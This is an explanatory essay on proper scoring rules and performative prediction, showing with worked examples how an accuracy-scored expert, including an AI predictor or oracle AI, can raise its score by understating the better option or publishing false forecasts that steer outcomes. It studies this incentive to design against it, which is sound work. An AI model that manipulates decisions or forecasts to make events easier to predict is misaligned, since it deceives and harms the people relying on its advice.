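# Experts whose predictions guide decisions: why accuracy scoring invites manipulation, and how to design advice that avoids it

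## How forecasts are scored, and what changes when someone acts on them

Organisations that face a choice often ask an expert what is likely to happen, and then act on the answer. The expert may be a person, a trader in a betting market or an AI system trained to predict. Since the 1950s, statisticians have known how to pay experts for accuracy so that they earn most, on average, by stating honest probabilities. This result assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. That assumption can fail once someone acts on the forecast, and an expert can then sometimes earn more by nudging the decision toward the option whose outcome is easiest to predict. The problem belongs partly to statistics and partly to mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to do what the designer wants.

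*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The company is the decision-maker, which much of the literature calls the "principal". It asks an expert how likely each investment is to turn a profit. The expert reports probabilities, and the company reads them and picks an investment, which then makes a profit or a loss. Finally, the company pays the expert by a formula that both sides knew beforehand and that depends on the report, the choice and the result. For an AI system, the "payment" is the number that training increases, rather than money.

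### Paying for honest probabilities

Suppose an expert forecasts the chance of rain, and no decision depends on the forecast. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number, which is the expert's payment. The simplest to work with is the quadratic score, or Brier score. Let f be the forecast probability of rain, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The penalty is (f − y)², and the score is −(f − y)², so higher is better. (Some texts add up the penalty over both outcomes, which only doubles every number.) Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

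Suppose the expert believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she says 70%, her penalty is 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it doesn't, so her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, her expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. It is also 0.25 if she hedges by saying 50%, and it is 0.30 if she says 100%.

No other report beats 70%, and a line of algebra shows why. An expert who believes the probability is p and reports f expects a penalty of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to

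(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The expert's report f appears only in the term (f − p)², which reaches its minimum of zero when she reports her belief p.

A scoring rule is *proper* if an expert who cannot affect the outcome maximizes her expected score by reporting her true belief, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. A flat fee of $5 is proper, as Chen and colleagues point out, but not strictly proper, because the expert earns the same whatever she reports. Paying her the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred is not even proper. If she believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.70, so she will exaggerate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses this "linear score" as intuitively appealing but improper.

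The other standard choice is the logarithmic score, which gives the expert ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − f) if it does not. An expert who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of about −0.61 from reporting 70% and about −0.76 from reporting 90%, so honesty is again the better choice. The logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes much more harshly than the Brier score. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, whereas an expert who gives probability zero to something that then happens loses an infinite amount under the logarithmic rule. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open ranks its users by Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) observes that the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed, is also the cross-entropy loss that developers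 use to train large language models.

There are infinitely many other strictly proper scoring rules, and they can all be built the same way. Each starts with a strictly convex (upward-curving) function G of the probability and the line tangent to G at the expert's reported probability. The expert's payment is the height of that line at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, this construction produces all the strictly proper scoring rules and no others.

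### Predictable events pay better

In the rain example, the honest expert still expected to lose 0.21, which is the p(1 − p) term in the formula. Honest reporting cannot reduce this term, because it measures how uncertain the event is given what the expert knows. It is largest for a coin flip and zero when the outcome is certain.

| Probability of the event | Honest expert's expected Brier score | Honest expert's expected logarithmic score |
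|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 25% | −0.19 | −0.56 |
| 10% | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.06 |

Hudson (2024) states in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the underlying probabilities are more extreme. This is true of rules that treat the two outcomes alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do, but an asymmetric rule may give its lowest expected score at a probability other than 50%. Still, no strictly proper rule can give the same expected score for every belief. An honest expert with belief p has an expected score of G(p), and G cannot be constant because it is strictly convex.

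None of this does any harm in weather forecasting. A forecaster in a steady climate will score better than an equally able colleague somewhere stormy, but neither can change the weather. Gneiting and Raftery advise only that people who rank forecasters compare them on the same set of situations, since otherwise a high score may reflect an easy season or location. McCarthy, who gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956, explicitly assumed the necessary condition, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Most later work takes this assumption for granted, according to Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), who set out to drop it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

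Without it, the expert can influence the remainder, p(1 − p). Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds traffic jams on Route A hard to predict. If the forecaster predicts a terrible jam there, all the drivers take Route B, where traffic is easy to predict. The forecaster then gets a good score for Route B and is never penalized for the false alarm about Route A.

In ordinary forecasting, where the expert can't affect the outcome, adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome, such as an extra dollar whenever it rains, doesn't change her best report. Waghmare and Ziegel count two scoring rules that differ only by such a bonus as equivalent. This equivalence fails when the expert has some influence over whether it rains, because the bonus gives her a reason to make it rain.

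### Selecting an option and changing behaviour

A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of the event it predicts. It can do this by informing actions or by changing what people expect (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

A forecast that informs a decision influences which option the decision-maker chooses. The company reads that solar is more likely to be profitable, so it builds solar. The forecast affects what happens only through that choice, because it doesn't change sunshine or electricity prices.

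Publishing a forecast can affect the outcome by changing people's expectations, even if nobody commissioned it as advice on a choice between options. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money, so a high published probability helps cause the run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry in economics to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Forecasts can also help make themselves true. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. A traffic service has the opposite effect when it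 predicts that a road will be empty and drivers fill it in response.

Many real cases mix the two. Hudson lists forecasts of crime, which affect where police deploy, and forecasts of inflation, which affect how consumers behave. Crime forecasts affect outcomes mostly through an authority's choice, and inflation forecasts mostly through publication, though central banks read inflation forecasts too.

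A forecast can affect events through the public's reaction or through the option a decision-maker selects, and the two call for different remedies. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which do. Keeping a forecast secret from the public keeps it from causing a bank run, but a sealed report that only the decision-maker reads still determines which option she takes. Publishing a forecast also raises the question of whether any forecast remains correct after people have reacted to it (a *fixed point*).

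In both situations, an expert can get a good score in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means predicting well under existing conditions, and steering means changing the conditions to make prediction easier. The decision-maker cannot tell from the score alone which one produced it.

### Conditional predictions, decision rules and decision markets

A decision-maker needs a *conditional prediction*, which is a forecast of what will happen under each option if that option is taken. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects future temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution, without predicting which scenario will occur. In Chen and colleagues' energy example, an expert might report a 2/3 chance of profit if the company invests in solar and a 2/5 chance if it invests in wind.

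A *decision rule* specifies how the decision-maker uses the reported predictions to choose an option. The most obvious one is the *max rule*, which means choosing the option that looks best according to the report. A decision rule can also involve chance, such as choosing the best-looking option nine times in ten and a random one otherwise.

From here on, we use an example in which option A succeeds with probability 50%, option B succeeds with probability 25%, and the decision-maker wants success. If the expert reports both numbers honestly, the max rule correctly selects A. But an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.25 for A and −0.19 for B, so the expert can raise their expected score by talking the decision-maker out of A.

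Many experts can take part through a market. In the prediction markets that Chen and colleagues analyse, traders take turns replacing the current public forecast with their own, and each receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A trader cannot alter the earlier forecast, so for a fixed event, a strictly proper score still makes honesty the best choice for anyone who considers only the current trade. A *decision market* is a set of such markets, one per option, in which the organiser cancels all bets in the markets for options not taken. *Policy Markets*, an essay from the 1990s, gives the example of bets on whether the United States will go to war, which are called off if Clinton is not elected. The price of such a bet estimates the chance of war if Clinton wins.

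In *My Best Idea* (2026), on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson recalls that he first posted the idea in April 1996 and says that organisations have begun to try it only in the last few years. Markets with conditional prices are older than those trials. In 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets let traders bet on what share of the presidential vote each party would win if the Republicans nominated a particular candidate. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) uses those prices to show how such a market could support a decision.

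Cancelling the bets on untaken options seems like the only fair thing to do, because there is no result to settle them with. If the company builds solar, nobody will learn how the wind investment would have turned out, so the 2/5 forecast can't be checked. This is the biggest difference from an ordinary forecasting contest, where the organiser eventually scores every question. Here only the option taken produces an outcome, and the expert's report helps determine which option that is, so she has some influence over which of her forecasts get tested.

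### What the expert is assumed to want

Unless stated otherwise, the expert cares only about maximising her expected score. She has no preference between solar and wind, does not mind risk, does not have to pay for research to form her beliefs, and can affect events only through her reports. Chen and colleagues use essentially this model and contrast it with Boutilier's 2012 work, in which the expert has preferences about what the decision-maker does and the decision-maker has to compensate her for giving them up.

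Real advisers often have a stake in the decision, like Boutilier's expert. A consultant may own shares in a wind-turbine firm, for example. It still makes sense to start by assuming an expert with no such stake, because this isolates the problem that accuracy scoring itself creates. Even this expert gains a stake in the choice when different options offer different expected scores. Later sections relax the assumption.

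For AI systems, Oesterheld and colleagues make the further idealising assumption that one can ascribe beliefs to the system and so call its reports honest or dishonest. Treating the system as a maximiser of expected score is a separate assumption. A developer who trains a model with the logarithmic score has chosen a strictly proper rule, but whether the trained model considers the effects of its predictions when choosing them depends on how the training works and what the model has learned from it.

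## How an expert gains by making the worse option look better

The example with options A and B comes from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who were the first to study accuracy scoring when the decision-maker acts on the forecasts. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) uses a television example of the same situation. A broadcaster has one free slot and wants to know how likely each candidate show is to draw ten million viewers. Suppose, as before, that show A has a 50% chance of reaching the target and show B has 25%.

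### One false number

If the expert reports honestly, the broadcaster airs A, and her expected logarithmic score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If she instead reports 20% for A and leaves B at 25%, B looks like the better show, so the broadcaster airs it, and her expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.56. (Othman and Sandholm use base-10 logarithms, which give −0.30 and −0.24.) Boeken and colleagues show in their version of the example that the Brier score gives the same ranking.

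The expert could also try to get B on air by exaggerating its chances, but this doesn't pay:

| Report for A | Report for B | Show that airs | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | −0.19 | −0.56 |
| 50% (true) | 51% (false) | B | −0.26 | −0.70 |

Exaggerating B's chances lowers the expert's expected score, because B airs and her forecast is scored against the result. But she can understate A's chances without penalty, since A never airs and that forecast is never scored. She could even report 0% for A under the logarithmic rule without risking an infinite loss.

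Suppose the broadcaster pays the expert $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier penalty. The honest expert expects to earn $750 and the dishonest one $812.50. Dishonesty therefore earns the expert an extra $62.50 on average, while cutting the broadcaster's chance of a hit from 50% to 25%. The expert's gain is the same whether a hit is worth $10,000 or $10 million to the broadcaster, so the temptation is just as strong when more is at stake.

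Her track record won't reveal the false forecasts either. If she does this in a hundred similar cases, about 25 of the hundred shows that air will reach the target, as she forecast. Only her true forecasts can be checked against results, because the false ones are all about shows that never aired.

### Why a better formula does not help

Othman and Sandholm proved that a designer has very limited options for fixing this with a different scoring rule. Their results follow from a few short arguments.

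The strongest standard for a scoring rule is strict properness, which means that the expert loses something by misreporting any number, including the one for the option not taken. No scoring rule can meet this standard if the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same report always leads to the same choice. Suppose two experts, Ann and Ben, both believe that A has a 50% chance, but Ann thinks B has a 25% chance and Ben thinks it has 10%. Under the max rule, either expert's honest report puts A on air. The scoring formula may pay different amounts for the two reports because they give different numbers for B. But Ann and Ben agree about A, the only show that will produce a result, so they agree on the expected payment for each report. If one report earns more, the other expert should copy it. If the two earn the same, neither expert has a strict reason to be honest about B.

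The argument needs two reports that lead to the same option and agree about it, but differ about another. Every deterministic decision rule allows such a pair. Suppose there are two options, A and B, with three possible forecasts for each, which makes nine possible reports. To avoid a pair like Ann's and Ben's, the rule can choose A after at most three reports, one for each forecast about A, and B after at most three, for the same reason. That leaves at least three reports after which the rule can't choose either option.

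Chen and Kash extend the result to many decision rules that involve chance. If a decision rule sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen, and the forecast for that option could change without affecting the other options' chances, no scoring rule is strictly proper for that decision rule. Chen and colleagues explain that experts have no incentive to be accurate about options that are never tested.

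So the designer has to settle for a scoring rule and decision rule that are *quasi-strictly proper*, meaning that they strictly reward honesty about the option taken and give no reason to lie about the others. This is nearly as good for a decision-maker, because it still leads to the right choice. Chen and Kash had to repair Othman and Sandholm's original definition, which went wrong when options tie. If an expert thinks both shows have a 50% chance but reports 40% for A, B airs and she loses nothing, even under the rule Othman and Sandholm proposed. The repaired definition allows this because her false report is about the show that didn't air.

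For the max rule, quasi-strict propriety imposes two conditions on the payments, both concerning G, the honest expert's expected score. The argument about Ann and Ben shows that, under a proper rule, G can depend only on which option the decision-maker takes and how likely that option is to succeed.

The first condition is that the expert is indifferent between the options when they are equally likely to succeed. Suppose the formula paid a $10 bonus whenever A aired. An expert who believes that A has a 50% chance of success and B has 50.1% should report those numbers, so that B airs. But if she reports 49.9% for B, A airs and she collects the bonus, while the rest of her expected pay hardly changes. Any difference in pay between equally promising options, however small, would tempt an expert whose beliefs are close enough to a tie. The same function G(p) must therefore apply to both options.

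The second condition is that G rises with the probability of success. Suppose the expert believes that A succeeds with probability p and B with a lower probability q. If she reports both honestly, A airs and she earns G(p). If she understates A until it looks worse than B, but still reports B honestly, B airs and she earns G(q). To remove this incentive, G(p) must be at least as large as G(q) whenever p is larger than q. G must also be strictly convex, as in the previous section, because the rule must strictly reward honesty about the option taken. A strictly convex curve has no flat stretches, so G must keep rising as the probability goes from 0 to 1.

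The Brier and logarithmic scores both violate this second condition, because their expected scores are lowest at 50%. Every *symmetric* scoring rule also violates it. A rule is symmetric if swapping success and failure in both the forecast and the outcome leaves the score unchanged. Under such a rule, an honest expert expects the same score from an option with a 25% chance of success as from one with a 75% chance. But the second condition requires G(75%) to be larger than G(25%), so no symmetric rule can be quasi-strictly proper with the max rule.

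### What a designer gives up without symmetry

If the only outcomes are success and failure, giving up symmetry is easy. Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric scoring rule that works with the max rule by paying the expert more when the chosen option succeeds.

This gets harder when there are many outcomes, because the designer has to say how good each one is. A symmetric rule depends only on whether the forecast was right, so the broadcaster can wait until the forecasts are in to decide how many viewers a prize or a scandal is worth.

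Hudson considers this especially important for AI predictors. One safety proposal, oracle AI, would restrict highly capable systems to making predictions instead of letting them pursue goals. Training such a system with an asymmetric score would require someone to write down what people value, a notoriously difficult part of AI alignment that a symmetric score avoids. A system trained to maximise an asymmetric score would also have a stake in the outcome.

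### Long shots and open-ended options

A symmetric rule doesn't always tempt the expert to lie. With the Brier score, if A succeeds with probability p and B with a lower probability q, getting B chosen changes the expert's expected score by

p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)(1 − p − q).

In the television example, this is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The first factor is always positive, so the expert gains exactly when p and q add up to less than 100%. The size of the gain differs under other symmetric, strictly proper rules, but the condition is the same.

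This means the danger is greatest when every option is unlikely to succeed. A drug company might have to choose between a compound with a 10% chance of approval and one with a 2% chance. An expert scored for accuracy would prefer the second, because its failure is almost certain. If the chances were 90% and 60%, accuracy scoring alone would lead her to prefer the better compound. The same is true of a choice between two procedures that avoid an accident 99% and 95% of the time, because the safer procedure is also the more predictable one.

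The bias can be much larger when an option has many possible outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends one option and forecasts its outcome. The best option leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, while a bad option always leads to the same bad outcome. They use a version of the quadratic score equal to twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. An honest forecast scores 2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m for the good option and 2 − 1 = 1 for the bad one.

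Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the bad one is bankruptcy. The good option leads to bankruptcy one time in ten and the bad option always does, yet the expert's expected score is 0.1 if she recommends the good option and 1 if she recommends the bad one. With a hundred outcomes, her expected score from recommending the good option falls to 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, the gap between the two options is ln m for m outcomes, so it grows without limit as outcomes are added. Her recommendation of the bad option is dishonest, but she doesn't have to state any false probabilities to make it.

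The number of outcomes depends partly on what the decision-maker asks. A company that asks only whether a new product will make a profit has two outcomes to score. If it asks for revenue to the nearest million, it has many, and the expert expects a far lower score from a launch with very uncertain revenue than from closing the division. Under any symmetric, strictly proper rule, her expected score is lowest when all the outcomes are equally likely.

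### When even the tested forecast is false

Under the max rule, the expert's best lie still gives the decision-maker a true forecast for the option taken. Boeken and colleagues show that under other decision rules, the forecast for that option can be false too.

Suppose the broadcaster already runs show A and will replace it with B only if the forecast for A is 40% or less and the forecast for B is 40% or more. The true chances are still 50% and 25%. An honest report keeps A on air and gives the expert an expected Brier score of −0.25. If she reports 40% for both shows, B airs. Overstating B's chance lowers her expected score by (0.40 − 0.25)² = 0.0225, but an honest forecast for B would score 0.0625 higher than one for A, because B's outcome is easier to predict. Her expected score is therefore −0.21, higher than the honest score. Both of her forecasts are wrong, including the one for B,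 which the broadcaster can check.

Making the decision partly random doesn't solve this by itself. Boeken and colleagues let the decision-maker pick a show at random one time in three and use the rule above otherwise. Each show then has some chance of airing whatever the expert reports, so any forecast might be checked against a result. The expert still scores higher with the false report, at about −0.22, than with an honest one, at about −0.24.

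Their general theorem concerns ordinary scoring rules, which depend only on the outcome and the forecast for the option taken. If such a rule gives a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event a higher expected score than a perfect forecast of a hard one, it cannot guarantee honesty about the option taken for every way the decision might depend on the report. The Brier and logarithmic scores both meet this condition. In the example, the perfect forecast of A scores −0.25, while the wrong forecast of B scores −0.21.

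The proof uses a decision-maker who takes the easy option only if the expert reports one particular false number for it, and otherwise takes the hard one. An honest expert therefore always gets the hard option, but by assumption she earns more by reporting the false number and getting the easy one. A similar construction works for decision-makers who give every option some chance, as long as the chance of picking the easy option at random is small enough.

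The proof relies on a decision rule triggered by one exact number, which nobody uses in practice. The rule with the 40% bar is more worrying, because organisations often require a newcomer to clear a threshold. The theorem means that an organisation can't use an off-the-shelf accuracy score and expect honest answers regardless of how it uses them. It still allows scoring rules built for one known decision rule, such as the asymmetric rule for the max rule.

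### When the incentive is weak or absent

The expert has no reason to distort the choice if the decision-maker wants what the score rewards. Chen and Kash mention a decision rule, which they call strange, that picks the option whose success probability is farthest from 50%. A symmetric quadratic score is quasi-strictly proper with this rule because the rule picks the most predictable option, which is also the one that gives the expert the highest expected score.

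The incentive also disappears if the options are equally predictable. If A has a 75% chance and B has 25%, an honest forecast of either earns the same expected Brier score, about −0.19. The expert then neither gains nor loses by getting B chosen, so a small side interest in B would be enough to make her promote it.

If the report has little influence on the decision, the incentive to lie is weak. Suppose the broadcaster follows the forecasts with probability r and otherwise airs A regardless. Reporting 20% for A is now risky, because if A airs anyway, the expert's expected penalty is 0.34. She can still gain from a subtler lie, reporting the same number x for both shows but with B slightly higher. Her expected penalty is then 0.1875 + (x − 0.25)² if B airs and 0.25 + (x − 0.5)² if A does. The weighted average is lowest at x = 0.5 − 0.25r, where it equals 0.25 − 0.0625r².

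Her penalty would be 0.25 if she were honest, so lying gains her 0.0625r². If the broadcaster always follows the forecasts, the gain is the same 0.0625 as before. If it follows them one time in ten, she reports about 47.5% for both shows and gains 0.0006, a hundredth of the original gain, which even a slight preference for honesty could outweigh. But the gain reaches zero only if her report has no influence on the decision, and then the broadcaster has no use for the forecast in making it.

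Finally, if only one option is available, the expert can't influence which of her forecasts gets scored. A strictly proper score then gives her a reason to report what she believes, as it does for a weather forecaster, provided that the forecast doesn't also change how people behave.

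## When a published forecast changes its own outcome

The television expert could influence events only through the choice of show. Suppose instead that an expert publishes the probability p of some event, and people read it and react. Let f(p) be the true probability of the event after they react. In weather forecasting f is constant, because the chance of rain is the same whatever the expert publishes. For a bank run, f may rise steeply with p.

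A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty for published forecasts. If an expert publishes 20% knowing that her announcement will raise the chance to 35%, then 20% isn't what she believes, and readers can't rely on it.

### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

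For their example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues use the reaction function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct once published. If the newspaper publishes 10%, most depositors leave their money in the bank and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 90%, enough of them rush to withdraw their money that the chance rises to 90%. An honest expert could publish any of the three, even though the choice greatly changes the bank's risk of a run.

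A correct forecast can also do harm. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as forecast. By contrast, a high estimate of readmission risk prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so a useful forecast looks wrong.

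Sometimes every possible forecast makes itself inaccurate. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 wave is above 50%, and the wave comes only if they don't. A forecast of 80% leads to distancing and no wave, while a forecast of 30% leads to no distancing and a wave. The forecaster can avoid this by predicting separately what will happen with distancing and without it, the approach described in the next section.

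The Covid example has no fixed point because the reaction jumps at 50%. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, showed that a fixed point must exist if the reaction is continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a graph of the true probability against the published one, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Because a probability must lie between 0% and 100%, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at a published 0% and ends on or below it at a published 100%. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

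This result answered Morgenstern's claim that authoritative economic forecasts invalidate themselves. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on it in his influential work of 1961, while some later critics argued that reactions in social life are so rarely continuous that the result seldom applies. Discontinuous reactions do occur in practice. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

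### Which forecast of a bank run pays best

When several forecasts would be correct, accuracy scoring gives the expert a reason to prefer some of them.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.05 |

Among the three honest forecasts, the expert will avoid 60%, because a run is then hardest to predict. She has no preference between 10% and 90%, although the bank is fairly safe if she forecasts 10% and probably ruined if she forecasts 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between two others gives the expert a lower expected score than at least one of them. This is because G, the honest expert's expected score, is convex.

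She can score even higher by exaggerating. If she publishes 100%, the true chance rises to only 94.6%, but her expected score is higher than for any honest forecast. The logarithmic score deters her from claiming certainty because its penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited, but her best report is still about 97%, which makes the true chance about 94%.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually false

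The same thing happens when there is only one honest forecast and people react mildly. Suppose that

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3).

Each ten points that the expert adds to her forecast raise the true chance by three, and the only fixed point is 30%. Her expected Brier penalty is the formula for weather forecasting with f(p) in place of a fixed belief:

(f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The table lists the two terms separately, as penalties for error and for uncertainty.

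| Published forecast | True chance | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 15% | 25.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 0% | 21% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The expert gets her best score by publishing 15%. This forecast is 10.5 percentage points too low, which worsens her score by 0.011, but publishing it makes the event less likely and so easier to predict, which improves her score by 0.020.

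A small lie almost always improves the expert's expected score, because the penalty for error grows with the square of the error, while the benefit from reduced uncertainty grows in proportion to the error. If she publishes 29% instead of 30%, the error adds 0.00005 to her expected penalty and the reduced uncertainty subtracts 0.0012. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% can be her best report only if small changes to it have no effect on the event's probability, or if it is exactly 50%, where uncertainty is highest and a small change in either direction hardly reduces it.

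Oesterheld and colleagues prove this in general for smooth scoring rules. For a smooth reaction function drawn at random from any reasonably spread-out distribution, there is zero probability that the expert's best report is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%. They also show that every strictly proper rule has this problem for some reaction functions. For any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is that forecast and under which some false forecast scores higher.

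The proof starts from a world in which an event's true chance always equals the published forecast. The expert would then choose an extreme forecast, because near-certain events are easier to predict. The proof then changes this world slightly, so that the true chance ends up a little closer to 50% than the forecast. Now 50% is the only forecast that is exactly right, but an extreme forecast is still nearly right and scores better. Suppose, for example, that publishing a forecast p makes the true chance f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. An honest forecast of 50% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, while a forecast of 100% makes the event 95% likely and has an expected penalty of only 0.05.

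The direction of the lie depends on how people react. If they react against the forecast, so that f(p) = 0.3 − 0.3(p − 0.3), the expert overstates the danger to reduce it. She publishes about 34%, and the true chance falls to about 29%. In both versions she makes an unlikely event less likely. If the fixed point were above 50%, she would try to make the event more likely.

### How large the error can get

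Oesterheld and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the published forecast differs from the true chance by at most the slope of f times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, the slope is 0.3 and the forecast of 15% is 35 points from 50%, so the limit is 10.5 points, which equals the expert's error. No forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, so a slope of 0.3 cannot produce an error above 15 points.

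For other scoring rules, the limit is likewise the slope of f multiplied by the steepness of G and divided by the curvature of G. The steepness measures how much the expert gains when the event becomes more or less likely, and the curvature measures how heavily the rule penalizes a false report. The maximum error is about 22 points times the slope under the logarithmic score, compared with 50 under the Brier score. In the example, an expert paid by the logarithmic score publishes about 20.5% when the true chance is about 27%.

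These limits are useful only if someone knows roughly how strongly people react, so Oesterheld and colleagues simulated many reactions to measure the errors. For yes-or-no events with linear reactions, the worst error equals the Brier limit up to a slope of 0.5, where it is 25 points. At higher slopes, the worst error shrinks because the event's probability moves closer to the expert's exaggerated forecast.

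They then generated 1,000 random linear reactions for events with five possible outcomes, of which 948 ran to completion. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the published probabilities and the true ones, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. They conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points are common. The distance of the fixed point from an even spread over the outcomes predicted the error somewhat better than the strength of the reaction did. These are toy reactions, and nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones, but they show that large errors don't require a specially constructed example.

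### Scoring rules that shrink the error

For yes-or-no events, a designer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a rule for which the steepness of G is small compared with its curvature. An exponential G can do this. If its steepness is e^(Kp) for some constant K, its curvature is K times as large, and the error is at most the slope of f divided by K. With a slope of 0.3 and K = 30, the error is one percentage point. The expert in the example then publishes 31.4%, and the true chance is 30.4%.

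The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously with the true probability. With K = 30, the penalty for an error of a given size is about 3.3 million times as large when the true chance is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another, and that an AI system trained this way might predict well only where the stakes are high. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks.

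The exponential rule also gives the expert a stake in the outcome, because G rises with the probability of the event. In the bank-run example, a high enough K would lead her to publish a forecast close to 90%, the most dangerous of the three fixed points. Reversing the rule, so that G falls as the probability rises, would lead her towards 10% instead. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which outcome is better, as with the asymmetric rule for choosing between shows.

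With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any given strength of reaction, some error must remain whatever proper scoring rule the designer picks. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. An expert can move her forecast along a contour line of G, where honest reports would all earn the same. If the public's reaction to this move shifts the true probabilities to where G is higher, she gains. To deter her, the rule would have to penalize errors along the contour line heavily compared with the steepness of the surface, which requires contour lines that bend sharply. But a contour line that goes around most of the triangle can't bend sharply everywhere. For weak reactions, the unavoidable error in their proof is only about 0.013 times the strength of the reaction, so the theorem rules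 out a perfect rule without implying that the errors must be large.

### Optimal and stable forecasts

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced names for the two kinds of forecast compared so far, in work on machine learning models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. A *performatively optimal* forecast has the best expected score when each possible forecast is scored on the events it would bring about. A *performatively stable* forecast has the best expected score when the events it brings about are held fixed. In the example with one fixed point, 15% is optimal and 30% is stable. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, because the true probability has the best expected score when events are held fixed.

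Many researchers prefer optimality because it gives the lowest loss. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) agree in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, but note that optimal models are usually much harder to find and recognise. A developer can check that a model is stable by using it, collecting the resulting data and testing whether retraining would change it, but to check that it is optimal, she has to know what would have happened under every other model.

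If the loss measures only inaccuracy, though, seeking the optimum rewards the expert for making events easier to predict. Someone who wants honest information should prefer a stable forecast, even though its loss is higher. Stability also has a weakness, because it compares a forecast with alternatives only under the conditions the forecast created. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

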